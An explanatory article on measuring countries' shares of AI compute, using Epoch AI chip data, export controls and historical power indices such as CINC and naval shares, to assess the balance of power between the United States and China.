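# National shares of AI compute as a measure of the balance of power and the risk of hegemony

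## What a national share of AI compute is

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence systems, and a country's share is the part of the world total that belongs to it. The United States has the largest share and China the second largest. Of the AI compute delivered since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by the research organisation Epoch AI.

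Many people read such figures as a measure of power. If AI makes states richer and better armed, a state that holds most of the world's AI compute might be able to overrule everyone else. In international relations, a balance of power is a distribution in which no state can impose its will on all the others, while hegemony is a position in which no other state or likely coalition can check the leading one. A compute share is much narrower than either, and its size depends on several choices about how to count.

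### What AI chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer combines the weights with an input, such as a sentence or a picture, through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. To train the model, the computer processes a large amount of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the answers improve. Both tasks consist of simple calculations, many of which the computer can do at once.

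Ordinary processors handle many kinds of task tolerably well, whereas AI chips are specialised. *AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term for chips that are fast and efficient at AI calculations but slow and inefficient at others. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

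A training run takes more arithmetic when the model has more weights, when there is more data, and when the developer reuses the data more times. The largest projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). They need that many to finish in a practical amount of time. A job that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years, if the work divided perfectly among the chips.

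Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training the model, but a company with many customers runs many copies at once, all day. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a developer's supply of chips limits how large a model it can train and how much anyone can use that model afterwards.

### Why analysts count chips

Besides chips, AI developers need data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a trained model) and skilled people. Data and algorithms can be copied and used in many places at once, whereas a chip can be in only one place and be used by one owner or tenant at a time.

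In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues based a case for policy on that contrast. They argued that compute is quantifiable, detectable because large projects fill data centres with thousands of chips and draw a great deal of electricity, and excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. They also argued that its supply chain has very few firms at several key steps. According to Epoch AI's overview of the industry, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory inside them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand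 of New York State.

Sastry and colleagues' list of policy tools includes using public information about compute to estimate what AI capabilities an actor has or will soon have. Measuring national shares of compute applies this idea to states.

There are two reasons to partly discount the case Sastry and colleagues make. They wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which is fair for somebody with access to the machines or the owner's books, but measurement is harder for outsiders. Chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales, and in Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the bottom. Sastry and colleagues also conceded that their focus on neural networks, which need unusually large amounts of compute, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. Some specialised systems,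 possibly including military ones, need little of it.

### Operations per second and the H100-equivalent

A count of chips is a poor measure of compute, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Engineers rate chips by floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An operation is a single multiplication or addition, and "floating-point" refers to a way of storing numbers.

Totals in operations per second soon run to numbers that mean nothing to most readers, so analysts state them as multiples of a familiar chip. The common choice is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is an amount of compute equal to the peak speed of one H100:

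*compute in H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)*

Google's TPUv7, for instance, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's conversion uses each chip's speed at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI work, or on 16-bit numbers if the chip cannot handle 8-bit ones.

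Converting chip counts to H100e can change the measured growth in shipments. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Measured in H100e, shipments doubled to 2 million because the mix had shifted to faster models. The conversion relies on specified speeds, and a chip's performance in real work can fall well short of them.

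### The share as a fraction

With a unit in hand, the share itself is simple to write:

*a country's share = AI compute that belongs to the country ÷ AI compute of the whole world*

Calculating a national share of AI compute requires deciding what to count. Epoch AI's database tracks chips from the five largest designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of world capacity. It omits smaller designers' chips from both national and world totals, so it understates the share of a country that relies on them. Its data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. It counts chips that sellers have delivered, including some that can't be used yet because they will wait weeks or months for installation.

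The analyst must also choose between measuring the installed stock, which is all AI compute working at a given date, and new additions, which are the compute added within a period such as a quarter or a year. This choice matters more for AI compute than in most industries, where last year's purchases are a small part of the stock. AI compute grows so fast that recent purchases are a large part. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions had always grown at that rate and nothing wore out, 60% of the stock would be less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5) and 84% less than two years old (1 − 1/2.5²). For the same reason, Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its cumulative totals, since old chips make up so little of them.

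A country's share of the stock of AI compute can change a good deal in a year or two. Two analysts may also publish quite different shares for the same country in the same month and both be correct, if one measures the stock and the other measures recent deliveries.

### Host, owner and user

The hardest word in the fraction is "belongs". A chip may sit in one country, be the property of a company from another, and do the work of a tenant from somewhere else again. There are three reasonable ways to assign it:

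- **Share by location** is the part of world AI compute that sits on a country's territory.
- **Share by ownership** is the part that companies based in the country own, wherever the chips are.
- **Share by use** is the part that companies based in the country use, including what they rent abroad.

The shares of AI compute that a country hosts, owns and uses can differ widely. In an invented world with 100 units of compute, country A hosts 70, B hosts 10 and C hosts 20. A's firms own all the units in A and 15 of the 20 in C, and C's firms own the other 5. B's firms own the 10 units in B and rent 5 of the 15 that A's firms own in C. Owners use all the remaining units themselves.

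| | By location | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Country B | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Country C | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| A's lead over B | 7 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |

Every column counts the same chips, but A's lead over B is 60% larger by ownership than by use, and C is either a respectable second or a distant third, depending on the measure.

Which column to prefer depends on the question. Use is the natural measure of who can build AI models this year, since B's developers get as much work out of a rented chip as an owned one. But B keeps its 5 rented units only as long as A's firms and government allow the lease. A's 15 units in C are also exposed, because C could seize them or cut their power. If every government ended foreign leases and seized the foreign-owned chips on its territory, each country would be left with the units in the location column, which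 is a fair argument for watching that column when the subject is conflict. None of the columns counts Taiwan's role in fabricating the chips, though that role is also a source of leverage.

In practice, it can be hard to attribute compute to a single owner or user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company that rents it out, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, own very little compute in that dataset although they use a great deal. A technology company may share ownership of a data centre with outside investors or the site's developer. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. Data on shares by use are the scarcest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute individual developers have available, but so far it covers only the largest ones in the United States, so it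 can't be used to calculate national shares.

American export controls limit which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to which countries. They first covered where chips are located, then who owns them, and then who uses them. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated aim, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), was to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture high-end chips with military applications. Since 17 November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China at sites in other countries, a requirement the Bureau restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In April 2026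 Epoch AI still described Chinese customers' use of cloud compute abroad as generally permitted. On 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau began to require licences for chips bound for data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Policy has also loosened at times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, in return for a 25% payment to the government. The legality of this arrangement is in some doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Officials now review such sales case by case, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States.

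### Leading, pulling ahead and dominating

People who cite compute shares often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a state leads, that its lead is growing, and that its lead lets it dominate.

One set of shares for a single date is enough to show that a state leads, provided the gap is larger than the error. In the invented world, A leads B under every definition.

To show that the lead is growing, an analyst needs figures from at least two dates, measured by the same method. Suppose the world's stock rises in a year from 100 units to 250, and that A hosts 120 of the 150 new units while B hosts 7.5. A's total rises from 70 units to 190, and B's from 10 to 17.5. A's lead by location therefore grows from 7 to 1 to nearly 11 to 1. If new units keep dividing in the same way, the lead will approach 16 to 1, the ratio among the additions, so the additions are an early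 sign of where the stock is heading. B also has 75% more compute than it had a year before, which may matter more to its engineers than the ratio does.

The ratio and the gap can even move in opposite directions. If A had hosted 105 of the new units and B 22.5, the ratio would have fallen to 5.4 to 1, but the gap would have grown from 60 units to 142.5. A writer could fairly say that B was catching up or falling behind, and should state which measure they used.

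Whether A dominates depends on how its compute compares with that of B and C together, because hegemony, as defined above, concerns coalitions as well as single rivals. At the start of the example, A's lead over the two is only 2.3 to 1 by location, though it is 5.7 to 1 by ownership. Even this ratio does not measure what each side can do with its compute. If 10 units are enough for B to defend itself, A could hold 90 and still not get its way. But a modest lead in compute might produce AI so much better that B's units count for little. Scholars who ranked states by older indicators of power, such as steel output, faced the same difficulty, because a state can hold most of a resource without being able to make others obey.

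## What earlier share-based measures of power showed

Since the 1960s, political scientists have measured national power by countries' shares of soldiers, steel, warships and national income, much as analysts now use shares of AI chips. Several set a threshold, either a share or a ratio between two shares, at which a state counted as a great power, a challenger or a world leader. Their data go back far enough for researchers to compare the rankings with the wars that followed.

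### An average of six shares

The most widely used of these measures is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972. Its six components are military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) sets out the calculation. For every year, the compilers add up each component over all states, divide each state's amount by that total, and average the state's shares:

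*CINC = (sum of the state's six shares) ÷ 6*

The documentation gives the example of a state with shares of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 7.6%, which scores 0.031, the average of the six. If the 7.6% were missing from the records, the compilers would average the other five shares and the score would fall to 0.022. A state with all the world's soldiers, steel mills and people would score 1. The highest score on record is about 0.38, for the United States in 1945, according to *cow_nmc*, a manual page from the conflict research software package peacesciencer.

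The compilers made modest claims for the index. They tried to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, and left it to later research to determine how far these explain success in war or diplomacy. They wanted indicators that would mean roughly the same thing in 1816 as today, which left few candidates. They omitted geography because its effects depend on which two states one is comparing. They also omitted competent government because they saw it as affecting how well a state uses its capabilities, not as a capability itself.

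Even counting soldiers required deciding whose they were. The compilers usually excluded colonial troops under separate administration, such as Indian soldiers under British command, so Britain's share of military personnel leaves out many men who could have fought its wars. Mistakes can also distort a score. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* records that an earlier release gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. That one typing error, among some 72,000 values, raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11, even though the index's five other components diluted its effect. A share of AI compute has no other components to dilute an error.

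China overtook the United States on CINC in the 1990s, and in 2012 it scored about 0.22 to the United States' 0.14. Few people, if any, think China was one and a half times as powerful as the United States that year. The gap comes from the index's components. Population, urban population and military personnel make up half the score, and China also produced nearly half the world's steel in 2012, which the index counts by weight whether it is construction steel or the alloy in a jet engine.

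### Warships and the 50% line

In *Seapower and Global Politics* (1988), George Modelski and William Thompson used a narrower resource over a longer period. They set out to assemble basic data on the world's major navies from 1494 to 1993. They reasoned that a state needs naval strength to protect its long-distance trade and attack its rivals' trade, so the state with the most naval strength would be best placed to lead the world economy.

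Thompson and Karen Rasler restated the thresholds in a later chapter, *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*. A "global power" must have at least 10% of the naval capability of all global powers and must use its navy in more than one sea. A "world power" must have at least 50%. Only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have qualified as world powers since 1494.

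Modelski and Thompson changed the kinds of ship they counted over the five centuries their index covers. They counted armed, state-owned, ocean-going sailing ships until 1654, and then ships of the line, the largest sailing warships. A ship of the line needed 30 guns to qualify in 1655 and 60 from 1757. For later years they counted battleships, adopting a new standard after the more powerful *Dreadnought* type appeared. They smoothed the abrupt changes of the nineteenth century by giving naval spending equal weight. From 1946 the index combined aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines and two measures of the warheads on submarine missiles.

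Britain, the leader in 1816, had 66% of the world's warships that year. The United States, the later leader, had 61.3% of the world's warship tonnage in 1945 and 71.8% in 1949. *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited* (Mandle, 2025) gives these figures, taken mainly from the 1988 data. The British figure is a share of ships and the American figures are shares of tonnage, so they are not strictly comparable.

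CINC and the naval data can rank the same states quite differently. Mandle reports that in 1900 the United States had 18.8% of world capabilities by CINC, Britain 17.8% and Germany 13.2%. But the United States had not turned its resources into a matching share of ships. As late as 1915 it had only 12% of naval tonnage, behind Germany's 14.3% and far behind Britain.

The United States was also slow to turn its resources into diplomacy. Daniel Geller and J. David Singer counted a major power as a leading contender if it had at least 10% of the capabilities of all major powers, which makes the United States a contender from 1900. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, an appendix to a book on great powers, instead relies on a survey of what states did, and finds that the United States did not actively play that role until 1945. The 45-year gap suggests that a state's share of resources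 is not a reliable guide to its behaviour.

The same appendix notes that critics can call such cut-offs arbitrary because researchers choose them subjectively. Modelski and Thompson (1988), in *The Non-global Powers*, conceded that they had "definite expectations" about which states would qualify before they collected the data. Still, the 50% cut-off is less arbitrary than the 10% one, because a state above 50% has more than all the others in the count combined. The United States exceeds it, with 72% of AI compute by location. China has about 10%, so whether it would qualify even as a "global power" would depend on rounding.

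In data from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Rasler and Thompson found that rapid growth in new industries led to economic leadership, which led to a somewhat longer-lasting naval lead. If so, naval strength was partly a result of leadership, which is another reason for caution about treating a naval share as its source. Naval shares also understated some of the most dangerous challengers, such as Napoleonic France, whose strength was on land. Rasler and Thompson used a separate series of army shares for those challengers.

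### Parity between two states

A.F.K. Organski's power transition theory, set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that the danger of war comes when a challenger that dislikes the existing order draws level with the leading state. Organski reasoned that when the challenger is much weaker, it has no hope of winning and the leading state has no need to fight. Many theorists of the balance of power had thought instead that rough equality between great powers kept the peace, because neither side could expect to win.

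In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this with gross national product. They treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger's output, and later work in the same tradition usually puts parity between 80% and 120%. Among the strongest states, they found major wars only where a pair was roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and war broke out in only half of those cases. In this small set of cases, parity with overtaking looked like a necessary condition for war between the leading states but a poor predictor of it.

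Which countries counted as contenders depended on the resource measured. Organski and Kugler took the three largest economies, so their list for 1950 to 1975 included Japan but not China. Geller and Singer's rule, which used CINC data, included China instead of Japan over the same period.

China's recent position also depends on the measure used. In 2024 its economy was a little under two-thirds the size of the American economy at market exchange rates, but larger after adjustment for local prices. By CINC, China had overtaken the United States long before. It has about 14% as much AI compute as the United States (10 ÷ 72). Unlike a share of the world total, this ratio is not affected by chips that the analyst fails to count in third countries, because the world total cancels out.

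Mandle compared American decline with Britain's between 1885 and 1914. He found that the United States had declined on more measures than Britain had but kept a wider lead over its main rival. His statistical forecasts cast doubt on whether China would near parity in the coming decades. The same data can therefore show a lead that is both large and shrinking, and power transition theory gives more weight to the overtaking that may follow.

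### A single number for concentration

Shares and ratios describe particular states. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey also wanted a single measure of the whole distribution, because they were asking whether wars were more common when the major powers' capabilities were more concentrated. Existing measures of inequality were awkward to use because they also varied with the number of major powers, which ranged from five to eight over the period they studied.

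Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, explained the solution in 1973. Their index, CON, is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible with that number of states. It simplifies to

*CON = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]*

where *n* is the number of states. The result is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one state has everything, whatever the number of states.

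Suppose the United States has 72% of AI compute and China 10%, as in Epoch AI's account of chips delivered since 2022. The other 18% belongs to many countries, and the index requires a decision about how to enter them. As a single country, they make *n* = 3 and a sum of squares of 0.561, so

*CON = √[(0.561 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667] ≈ 0.58*

Split equally among 18 countries, the same 18% makes *n* = 20 and a sum of squares of 0.530, so

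*CON = √[(0.530 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95] ≈ 0.71*

Measured concentration has gone up, even though neither leading share has changed and more states now hold the rest of the compute. Ray and Singer intended this result. They argued that if one state has 90% of the military aircraft, inequality is greater in a group of five states than in a group of three, because a smaller proportion of the members holds the same amount. They thought the opposite view was reasonable for industrial concentration, because new firms, even small ones, have broken into the market. The sum of squared shares on its own, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, fits that view and falls from 0.56 to 0.53 in the example.

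Much of the jump in CON disappears once the list of countries is fixed in advance. With 195 countries, most of them at zero, CON is 0.75 if one country has the whole 18% and 0.73 if 18 countries share it. The scores are now almost the same, and their order has reversed. Comparisons of CON across years or databases should therefore use the same list of countries throughout, because splitting up the category "other" may by itself raise the index.

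Even with a fixed list of states, CON is not a test of hegemony, because it does not show whether the largest state outweighs a coalition of all the others. If three states have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the first outweighs the other two combined, and CON is 0.40. With shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, the two largest are close rivals, yet CON is higher, at 0.43. CON also stays the same if the two largest states exchange places.

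Share-based measures of power did not predict war consistently. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that more concentrated capabilities were associated with more war among the major powers in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances over 1816–1965. It found that concentrated power was associated with smaller wars once they had begun, while tight alliance blocs made wars more likely to begin. Nearly four decades after the original study, Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, were still asking whether concentration and war were connected. Compute is a single resource with only a few years of data, so there is no reason to expect its concentration to predict war better.

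### Gross and net resources

Michael Beckley's explanation for many of these failures, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), is that the standard indicators count assets and ignore costs. A large population produces a lot, but it also eats, needs policing and needs protecting, and what a state can use against others is whatever remains. Gross measures such as GDP and CINC therefore exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. He proposed a rough substitute for net resources:

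*net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person*

If two countries have the same GDP and one has four times the population, the smaller one scores four times as high.

Beckley tested the net measure on long rivalries in which gross and net resources predicted different winners, including that between Britain and China in the nineteenth century, when China had enormous gross resources and kept losing. He also compared the measures over wars and lesser disputes from the past two centuries, and the net measure predicted the winner more often than GDP or CINC did. When he put it into statistical models that other scholars had published, it generally fitted the data better.

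This is good evidence that efficiency matters, but weaker evidence for the particular formula. The formula is equivalent to GDP squared divided by population, and doesn't subtract any costs. A country that doubles its output with the same population quadruples its score, which has no basis in accounting. A net measure also doesn't capture how much each side is willing to spend on a given war. The United States was far ahead of North Vietnam on all of these indicators and still lost.

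A compute share is a gross measure. It includes some chips that don't yet have electricity, some that run at a fraction of their speed, and many used for shopping recommendations, which no government would count as power. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a handbook for analysts, treats a state's strategic resources, its ability to convert them and its proficiency in combat as separate parts of military capability. Chips are a strategic resource, so a state can have a high share of them and still be poor at converting resources or at combat.

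### What the Washington Treaty fixed

Governments have occasionally written shares into law. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 31% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 31% |
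| Japan | 315,000 | 18% |
| France | 175,000 | 10% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10% |

The treaty stopped an expensive race in the largest ships. The parties scrapped old vessels and abandoned many new ones, and Britain accepted equality with the United States without a war. The ratios worked partly because the ships were easy to see and took years to build. The treaty also limited the size of each ship and its guns. Without those limits, tonnage would have been a poor unit for comparing fleets.

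The treaty set separate ceilings for aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, and navies built large cruisers up to the size limit. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines only in another treaty, signed in London in 1930.

The same ratio also gave a navy different relative strength in different oceans. Japan could keep most of its fleet in the western Pacific, while Britain and the United States had interests elsewhere, so three-fifths of a rival's tonnage might be enough for local superiority. The signatories understood this and paired the ratios with a freeze on new bases and fortifications across much of the Pacific. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at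 the end of 1936. In the Pacific war that followed, carriers mattered more than battleships, whose tonnage had been central to the treaty.

The treaty fixed each country's share of naval tonnage to the ton, but it could not determine which ships would matter, where they would be, or whether a government would keep accepting its share.

### Compute as a component of power

The simplest way to bring compute into this tradition would be to add it to CINC as a seventh component, weighted equally with the other six. In a rough calculation that combines the 2012 scores with the compute shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, the American score rises from 0.14 to 0.22 and the Chinese score falls from 0.22 to 0.20, which puts the United States ahead. The scores and compute shares are from different years, so the results don't estimate either country's power today. But they show that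 equal weighting is a strong assumption about AI, because it treats a 1% share of the world's AI chips as worth as much as a 1% share of its people.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) went further and proposed compute as the main unit. It measures a nation's AI power in zettaFLOPS, where one zettaFLOPS is a thousand billion billion operations per second. It adds three counts of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, covering the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. It estimates the OpenAI and Oracle data centre in Abilene, Texas, at about 1 zettaFLOPS.

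Clancy and Naugle base their model counts on an analogy with fighter aircraft. An air force with a few modern jets may beat one with many old ones, and a country that has designed several generations of jets has experience that a buyer lacks. Clancy and Naugle base their measure of AI sovereignty, the extent to which a nation controls its AI independently, on an analogy with a borrowed aircraft carrier, which a navy can lose when the lender objects. They divide the compute a nation controls by all the compute available to it, and do the same for models.

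The paper's proposal deals with dependence more directly than CINC does, but it remains a sketch. The paper describes its measures as notional and contains no national scores, only estimates for eleven large data centres, ten of them American and one Chinese. It assumes without testing that AI becomes an instrument of national power. It defines a generation as five frontier models, a number it describes as arbitrary, and its model leaves out improvements in efficiency.

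The sovereignty ratio is also easy to misread, and is useful only alongside the total compute a country uses. In the invented world of the previous section, country B uses 15 units of compute and owns 10 of them, so its sovereignty is 67%. Country C owns all 5 units it uses, so its sovereignty is 100%, although it has only a third as much compute to use as B.

Clancy and Naugle partly adjust their measure from gross to net. They assume that chips work at 80% of capacity in training and 40% in serving users, and that only about a tenth of the theoretical speed then reaches the task, because memory cannot supply data fast enough. One zettaFLOPS of chips serving users would deliver about 0.04 zettaFLOPS. The supplement's example applies only the first discount and gives 0.4, apparently by mistake. But if the discounts are the same for every country, they cancel out of the shares. A net measure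 in Beckley's sense would need separate figures for each country, which are much harder to obtain than chip counts.

### Old chips and rented chips

Older indicators could be years out of date and still be useful because what they measured changed slowly. The Washington Treaty generally let a navy replace a capital ship 20 years after completion, and a country's share of world population barely changes in five years. The current release of CINC ends in 2022, the year Epoch AI's chip data begin. If the stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a share four years out of date would describe a stock less than 3% as large as the present one (1 ÷ 2.5⁴). An annual index of compute published after the usual delay for checking would therefore be of little use, but the data would still need to be checked.

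Modelski and Thompson's rising gun requirement is a better precedent than CINC's fixed list because they accepted that the unit had to change and recorded when and how they changed it. Converting chips to H100-equivalents serves a similar purpose by giving slower chips less weight, but it still counts all of them, whereas a ship with too few guns was not counted at all. A minimum standard may be more accurate for some tasks, since a million old chips scattered over hundreds of sites could not easily replace one modern cluster. However, changing the standard can create a false trend. In 2002, CINC's source for urban population switched from cities of at least 100,000 people to cities of at least 300,000, and the compilers warned of a jump in the series.

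Renting compute has fewer precedents. States have hired soldiers and chartered ships, but a company can start using a foreign data centre within minutes and lose access just as fast. None of CINC's components could be used from abroad in this way, so its compilers could mostly ignore the choice between counting by location, ownership or use. They did face that choice with colonial troops, and they adopted and published a rule. Compute shares also need a published rule, and anyone reporting shares by use should state how much of the compute is rented.

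Clancy and Naugle recount that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. American ownership did not protect them. CINC's compilers had a fair reason to leave geography out of a general index, but a study of which countries could keep their compute in a conflict has to include it.

The naval record also shows that an ally can replace the leader. Rasler and Thompson identify five global wars between 1494 and 1945, and the main challenger won none of them. Leadership passed from the Dutch to the British, and later from the British to the Americans, while the old and new leaders were fighting on the same side. An observer who tracked only the ratio between the leader and its chief enemy would have missed both changes.

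## Counts of data centres and cloud regions

The most direct way to find each country's share of AI compute is to list the machines that supply it, note where each one is, and add up their speeds. Most owners have little reason to publish what they have, so any such list is incomplete, possibly more so for some countries than for others.

### A list of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled 825 entries for existing and planned systems. It counted a system if it stood on a single campus, used AI chips, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating. The minimum rose with the leading system's performance, much as Modelski and Thompson raised the number of guns a warship needed to be counted. The minimum was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025.

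To find candidates, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. Software built on the language model GPT-4o extracted names and chip counts from these pages. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. It lists processor cores, so they divided by the number of cores on each chip to get a chip count. When a company gave only a vague figure, such as "thousands" of chips, they estimated the number and recorded their reasoning.

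Chinese systems were harder to assess. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for them, but announcements often gave the number of server racks instead of chips, a computing speed without its number format, or one total for several campuses. Pilz and colleagues withheld their search method and details that would identify the Chinese systems, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had later lost their content or carried malware. This protects the sources but makes the Chinese total the hardest part of the count for others to check.

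Before calculating shares, they removed 99 entries that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 doubtful ones and 113 that were not yet running, which left 470. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of these systems' total performance, measured in 16-bit operations per second, and China hosted about 15%. These are shares of the installed stock by location.

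The American lead over China is about 5 to 1 on that measure. In H100e it is nearly 8 to 1, with 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The H100e figures are higher for chips that do faster arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which evidently favoured the American systems.

The earlier figures are less reliable than the latest one. China's share in the dataset rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data. Someone drawing the same chart in early 2022 might have concluded that China was about to overtake the United States.

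### What the list leaves out

By comparing their list with outside estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced and how many the large companies held, Pilz and colleagues estimated that it covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varied widely by type of chip.

| Chip | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
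| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800, made for China | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 0% |

Coverage also varied by company. The list included 43% of the H100s that Meta was thought to own, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Among Chinese companies, it included 3% of ByteDance's comparable Nvidia chips and none of Tencent's. Nvidia and AMD like to publicise their customers' projects, whereas Google mostly uses its own chips internally and gains little by describing them. Governments also tend to be more open than companies, so a country whose machines are mostly government-owned will appear to have a larger share of compute than it does.

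Low coverage alone would not distort the shares. If the list contained exactly 15% of every country's compute, the shares would be correct. The trouble comes when coverage differs between countries:

*true lead of A over B = measured lead × (coverage of B ÷ coverage of A)*

If the list covers 10% of the American total and 20% of the Chinese total, a measured American lead of 5 to 1 corresponds to a true lead of 10 to 1. If those coverage rates are swapped, the true lead is 2.5 to 1. Assuming 15% coverage of all other countries, the United States has 84% of the world total and China 8% in the first case, compared with 63% and 25% in the second. All of these coverage rates lie within the range that Pilz and colleagues gave for the list as a whole.

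Pilz and colleagues checked the list's coverage of China against an estimate of the country's total 16-bit computing speed by the market research firm IDC. The list contained between 10% and 20% of that total in every year from 2020 to 2024. They took this as a sign that coverage of China was similar to coverage of the United States, and that the shares were therefore broadly right. They found no equivalent total for the United States, so they could directly check only the coverage of China.

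IDC's total also gives a rough estimate of China's share that doesn't rely on the Chinese part of the list. If the listed systems are 10–20% of world capacity, the world had about 6 to 12 × 10²¹ operations per second in March 2025. IDC's figure for China at the end of 2024 was 0.725 × 10²¹, which is 6–12% of that. The list may therefore have overstated China's share somewhat. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 10%, based on chip sales, also suggests this, though it covers a longer period.

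Missing a single large data centre can also change the estimated shares. Colossus, an xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, made up more than a fifth of the American total. If the researchers had missed it, they would have put the American share at about 70% and the Chinese share at about 19%.

None of this changes the finding that the United States hosted far more AI compute than China in early 2025. The list is much weaker evidence on whether the lead was growing, because small changes in coverage from one year to the next could create an apparent trend.

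### A ranking that counted plans

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data centre company TRG Datacenters, used the dataset that Pilz and colleagues built and Epoch AI maintains. It credited the top ten countries with a total of about 79 million H100e, although the whole world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The ranking gave the United States 39.7 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million. China came seventh with 400,000, although it had more clusters than any other country.

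Nearly all of the excess comes from planned clusters. In Epoch AI's table, 23 large clusters marked "Planned" make up almost all of the total for each of the top six countries.

| | Total in the ranking (million H100e) | Large planned entries (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 (12 entries) |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 (2 entries) |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 (3 entries) |
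| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 (1 entry) |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 (4 entries) |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 (1 entry) |

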